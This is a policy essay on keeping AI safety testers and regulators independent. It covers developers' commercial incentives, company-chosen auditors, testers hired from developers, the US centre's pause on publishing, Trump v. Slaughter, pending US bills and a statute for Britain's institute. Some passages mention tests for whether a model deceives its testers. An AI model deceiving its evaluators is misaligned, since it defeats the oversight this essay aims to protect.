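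The exemption is a good answer to the concern about startups, but it does little to address the concern about large rivals. For example, a law that required developers to withdraw a dangerous model would be much harder on those that let people download their models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Anthropic keeps its main models on its own servers, so it could comply more easily. Whether a safety rule favours one company depends on details like these, and officials can examine them without deciding whether the company's fears are genuine.

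Other evidence is mixed. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which is some sacrifice, although they had little choice after recent incidents. METR's review found Anthropic too relaxed about its own early warning threshold, which suggests the company doesn't exaggerate every danger. Still, a developer might profit most from saying that AI in general is terrifying but its own current model is fine, though an honest company would also say this if it were true.

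A belief can be sincere and commercially useful at once. If twenty founders start with different honest opinions about AI risk, and investors, customers and politicians reward some of those opinions more than others, the founders still in business after ten years will mostly be the ones whose opinions were rewarded, even if none of them has lied. The redactions in METR's report are another example. If AI progress is dangerously fast, Anthropic was right to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, and withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead.

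Optimism about AI can also be profitable, since someone who invests in technology startups gains if the government decides that fears of AI are overblown. Sacks worked for an investment firm while he was advising the president. His scepticism, like Amodei's concern, may be entirely sincere. Both men's financial interests give officials a reason to discount what they say, but don't show which of them is right.

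The discount an official should apply to a developer's warning can be large. If a developer would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, because the warning suits its business, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. An official who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should then raise that estimate to about 14%. A warning that cost the company money might have a ratio of 5, which would raise the same estimate to about 36%. The worry about AI risk also predates today's large developers, and many people who share it, including Gowers, have no AI products to sell. An official who was already worried for the same reasons as these people hasn't been captured just because Anthropic agrees.

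### Auditors the company chooses

American policy now relies heavily on outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. The agreement implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has set those standards.

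An Illinois law will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company can't cancel a legally required audit if it goes badly. But if the company picks and pays the auditor, it can hire a more lenient one the following year.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures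 were higher. The randomly assigned auditors were much more honest, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

This is better evidence for pooled funding than anything available about AI, but the checks on auditors' honesty would be hard to copy. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney and find out whether the auditor lied. Evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model deceived them, so a second evaluation may not show whether the first was honest. AI audits are therefore likely to work best on narrow questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and worst on whether its model is safe.

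There are also few auditors to assign. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and is too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority that METR lacks.

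The accountants' standard is reasonable for a profession with hundreds of thousands of members. If it were applied strictly to AI evaluation today, there might be nobody left who knew enough to find a hidden problem. METR's openness about these ties therefore helps somewhat, because readers know to be careful, but it does not make the evaluator any less friendly with the company.

### Combining the remedies

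| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Profit from a decision | Recruits who won't sell | Friendships and hopes of a job |
| Recusal | Influence on particular decisions | Expertise on those decisions | Too little of the job, if the conflict is broad |
| Waiting periods | Lobbying or rewards soon after leaving | Recruits, or salaries for idle staff | Favours for an employer further in the future |
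| Legal right of access | Withholding models from a critic | Lawsuits and less informal help | Control over what to volunteer |
| Guaranteed publication | Burying bad results | Less candour from companies | Influence over what evaluators study |
| Public funding | Reliance on a company's fees | Taxpayers' money | Reliance on ministers |
| Outside auditors | Companies marking their own work | Fees and scarce experts | Leniency, if the company chooses the auditor |

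Some of these requirements are of little use alone. An institute that has a right of access but can't publish may learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell anyone outside government, while a right to publish is no use to an institute that can't examine the models. Britain's institute seems to need a legal right of access most urgently, because it already has public funding and publishes many of its findings but depends on developers for the models. METR has plenty of access but limited control over publication.

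### Testers who used to work for developers

The people who know most about testing advanced models often learned to do so at the companies that make them. Irving, Christiano and Burns had all worked for developers. Researchers can learn much of the theory at a university, but few academics have worked on an unreleased model from a leading developer.

Suppose an institute has 20 testers, 12 of whom came from four developers, three from each. If it refused to employ anyone who had worked for a developer, it would have 8 testers. If it instead barred the 12 only from testing their former employer's models, it would have 17 testers for each developer. The narrower rule is better, provided that former employees neither hold shares in the developer they left nor are due to receive any.

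Even the narrower rule has a drawback, because the three testers who stay away from a company's model are probably the ones who know its weaknesses. The institute could let these testers suggest tests and have colleagues run them and judge the results. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, so a legal right of access would work better if the law also released them from any promise not to tell a safety body about a danger.

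Current testers will keep getting job offers as well. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A federal official negotiating with Anthropic would normally have had to leave the case. METR's milder remedy kept a scarce expert on a very small team, and a public safety body could do the same when a tester has already turned down an offer. A tester who is still considering an offer should stop working on that company's models until the matter is settled.

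## How far political leaders should control a safety body

A safety body that takes no money from developers still depends on politicians, who set its budget and choose its head. Much of that control is legitimate. Suppose testers estimate that a new model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm. Deciding whether the model's benefits justify that risk to the public is partly a value judgment. Ministers should make that judgment rather than testers, because voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk or too little.

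On this argument, elected leaders may overrule their experts and choose officials who share their outlook. A government that promised voters it would speed up or slow down AI development doesn't have to put someone who opposes that goal in charge of AI policy.

The same argument counts against letting leaders suppress the testers' findings. Voters can hold a minister responsible for taking a 3% risk only if they know the testers estimated it at 3%. A minister who hides the estimate avoids the accountability that justified leaving the decision to a politician.

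Suppression also makes the remaining reports less useful. Suppose a body tests 100 models and finds serious faults in 20. Its political leaders hold back 15 of the 20 bad reports because they are embarrassing, and 10 of the 80 good ones for real security reasons. The public then sees 5 bad reports among 75, or about 7% instead of 20%. Anyone who learns of the practice will also suspect all 25 models whose reports are missing, although 10 of them passed. A government that wanted an excuse to restrict developers could hold back good reports instead.

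A sensible division would let political leaders decide what to do about a model and let the testing body decide what its tests showed. Leaders could still avoid unwelcome findings about deception by never funding a test for it. But if a minister tells the testers in writing not to test for deception, voters can at least see that choice and object to it.

### The order to stop publishing

The American centre is the best test of this division so far. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the administration implemented a new executive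 order, and the centre would probably keep testing models internally.

The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason for some secrecy, since criminals could use even a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose one. But a testing body can usually leave out the dangerous details. Secrecy also weakens security when it keeps the people who defend hospitals and banks from learning what the newest models can do.

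Trump had signed the executive order a week earlier. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the centre or instruct anyone to stop publishing. It directs several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence against it, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The Commerce Department has a consultative role through NIST, the centre's parent body.

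The classified process covers only hacking, so it could explain silence about a model's hacking skills, but not about whether the model deceives its testers. The order also allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems could attract attackers. That is a reason to guard the files carefully, but it has little to do with publishing a summary.

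Rivalry between officials may also have played a part. Gizmodo reports that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a clash that June between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. None of this shows that the security reasons were insincere.

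### What the centre still published

The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST lists several publications from after June, including draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model, came out on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, followed six days later.

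The joint report gives detailed results on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The report gives an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable American models but does not name them. The GLM-5.2 assessment does name two American models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but both had been out for months and served only as points of comparison.

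The restriction therefore seems to have applied to the newest American models but not to Chinese ones. There are innocent explanations. Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3, so there was less to protect. American developers lend their models voluntarily and may expect confidentiality. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results described versions that the public can't use. However, the administration also wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and a leader with that aim would make the same choice about which results to publish.

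It is also unclear how much the order changed. In the year before the order, the model evaluations on NIST's list were already of Chinese models. The only joint pre-release test on the list dates from when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Outsiders don't know which finished reports, if any, the order kept from them.

### Two letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help American researchers and companies. He also pointed out that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe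 products.

In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the centre had no permanent head (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that it had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models spread Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers. Under Trump's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to publish such findings "as appropriate". The main findings of the GLM-5.2 assessment are consistent with Khanna's second complaint, since they cover capabilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda.

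Khanna's example is harder to defend on security grounds than withholding a report on hacking would be, because telling people that a chatbot avoids questions about Tiananmen Square does not help anyone carry out an attack. The centre might have dropped the test for lack of staff. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain why it was dropped and why the centre had removed information about its testing agreements with developers.

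Budd wanted American companies to stay ahead, and Khanna was worried about Chinese influence. Both needed published results to act on these concerns, and neither of their letters depended on a view about whether AI could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks AI is harmless has as much reason to want results published, since results that showed no danger would support that view.

### Reporting to the White House

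In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that someone had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), did not identify the office. It might be connected with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton leads the force. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so any influence it has over the centre comes from the president's backing.

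Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and nobody has pointed to an altered report. The arrangement's informality is still a reasonable worry. If the commerce secretary orders a change to a report, there will probably be a document that Congress can demand, but a phone call from a presidential aide may leave no record, and presidents often resist requests for their advisers' communications.

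Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both. Its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding nearer $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Even so, the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds Irving's nonprofit.)

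Transformer also describes how the Commerce Department came to restrict Anthropic's models in June. The centre seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks and the White House chief of staff. On the democratic argument, these people were entitled to decide, or at least the president was. It would have been better if they had decided with the results in front of them, and a direct line to the White House might make that more likely next time.

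A safety body can have access to political leaders without giving them control over its findings. The Associated Press compares the AI centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency also has a political head, but it publishes its crash data. The centre could likewise brief the White House every week and still publish its results.

The safety body is poorly placed to fight over a report while it has no permanent head. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time for such a fight, and may reasonably decide to save the effort for a dispute about NIST itself.

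### Who can fire the head

Macfarlane and Khan were hard to remove because they had fixed terms. Since 29 June 2026, American law has mostly not allowed a similar term for the head of an AI regulator, although such a term once looked like an obvious safeguard.

In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and held that the restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions.

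The court's reasoning resembles the democratic argument for letting ministers overrule testers. In the court's view, the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, who answers to the voters, and they can't do so if the president can't remove them. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

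On the same day, the court upheld the job protection of the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It cited the bank's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. A new AI regulator would struggle to claim such a tradition. The court also left open whether Congress may protect officials of a body that exercises no executive power. Its examples of executive power were issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies.

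A regulator that can block the release of a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its head at will. A body that only tests models and reports the results might not be exercising that power. Congress may therefore have more freedom to protect the testers than the people who act on their results, which would fit the division between findings and policy. But a court could decide that a centre inside the Commerce Department is simply part of the executive branch. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that parts of the ruling were "exceptionally broad". According to the newspaper, she thought it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

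It is also uncertain whether Congress can still restrict the removal of officials appointed by a department head rather than by the president with the Senate's approval. The Supreme Court has twice allowed such restrictions for certain officials, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* puts those precedents in doubt. For now the question is theoretical for the AI centre, because its head has no protected term, and Burns lost the post within days.

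Congress could protect the findings instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies follow. For example, a law could require the centre to publish each evaluation within 60 days, leaving out only dangerous details, and to send the complete version to a congressional committee. The president could still fire the director after a report was published, but the public would already have access to it.

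A similar case arose in economic statistics in August 2025, when Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. The bureau's fixed publication schedule helped keep the figures public but did not protect its head, and later heads know that they may also be fired after publishing weak figures.

A duty to publish would also not stop an obedient director from softening the wording or skipping a test. To prevent this, Congress would have to require the centre to announce its tests in advance and release the scores as well as a summary. The Congressional Research Service mentions stronger procedural checks, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners or more than a simple majority vote before an agency can act. These might slow a political takeover, but if an AI regulator had only a few weeks to assess a model, they might also delay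 its decision until after the developer had released the model.

### Three American bills

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three main plans for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article from that month, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The plans differ in how much they would leave to an official's judgment.

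| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Where an official's beliefs would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Deciding that a model is dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Every release decision |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Judging what evaluators see, and setting any limit |

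If the regulator were in the Commerce Department, its staff would work under the commerce secretary, a political appointee. The FRONTIER Act's history gives some idea of how close the supervision might be. The Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have established the existing centre in statute and let the secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. This version gave a secretary, presumably the commerce secretary, the power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Under such an arrangement, the secretary's beliefs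 about AI would matter more than any tester's.

Under *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire anyone with the final say over blocking a model, whatever term of office a bill sets. A secretary who appoints a director below that level could normally dismiss the director too, and it is doubtful how far Congress could prevent this.

Existing conflict-of-interest law would apply to the regulator's staff under all three plans, because it covers federal employees generally. But it permits waivers like the ones Sacks received, and the criminal statute exempts the president and vice-president. No recusal rule would stop a president who owns shares in a developer from overruling the regulator at that developer's urging. Congress could at least ban waivers for anyone who decides whether a model can be released. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need the strictest rules, since they would work beside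 the company's staff every day.

An approval system like the MONITOR Act's would also give leaders a stronger reason to interfere with findings. A harsh report from today's centre embarrasses a company, but under that system it could keep a product off the market. If the law required the regulator to publish its test results with every decision, a president could still order an approval, but voters would see any fault the testers had found.

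A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself prevent another order to stop publishing. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Because that department's mission is to promote economic growth, some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead. Moving the centre to the Department of War might reduce the pressure to please companies, but that department has even more reason to keep test results secret.

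### A statute for the British institute

Britain's institute has no statutory basis either. Ministers created and renamed it without an Act of Parliament, and they could close it the same way. According to Parallel Parliament, when an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave a noncommittal answer. The Lords received much the same answer that October. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill, but in December Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

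The questions to ministers have mostly been about power over companies, but an Act could also stop ministers from suppressing the institute's findings. Britain has more freedom than the United States to design such a law, because no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament for protecting an official's job.

Britain already has a working example in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy and the public finances and has been a statutory body since 2011. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The law gives the office complete discretion over its forecasts but forbids it to examine alternative policies. A chancellor may ignore a gloomy forecast but has to do so in public. Under a similar Act, the AI institute would publish its test results but have no say over whether ministers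 delayed a model. A committee could question any nominee for head of the institute about their views on AI risk before agreeing to the appointment.

The institute might lose influence if it became independent of ministers. According to Transformer, it has more influence across government than the American centre, and Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. An official who is supposed to be independent of ministers could hardly keep the adviser role.

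The Act would also need an exemption for details that could help an attacker, and ministers would be tempted to stretch it. Parliament could let a judge or a committee cleared to read classified material make the final decision on what stays secret. A minister would then have to show someone outside the government why publication would be dangerous.
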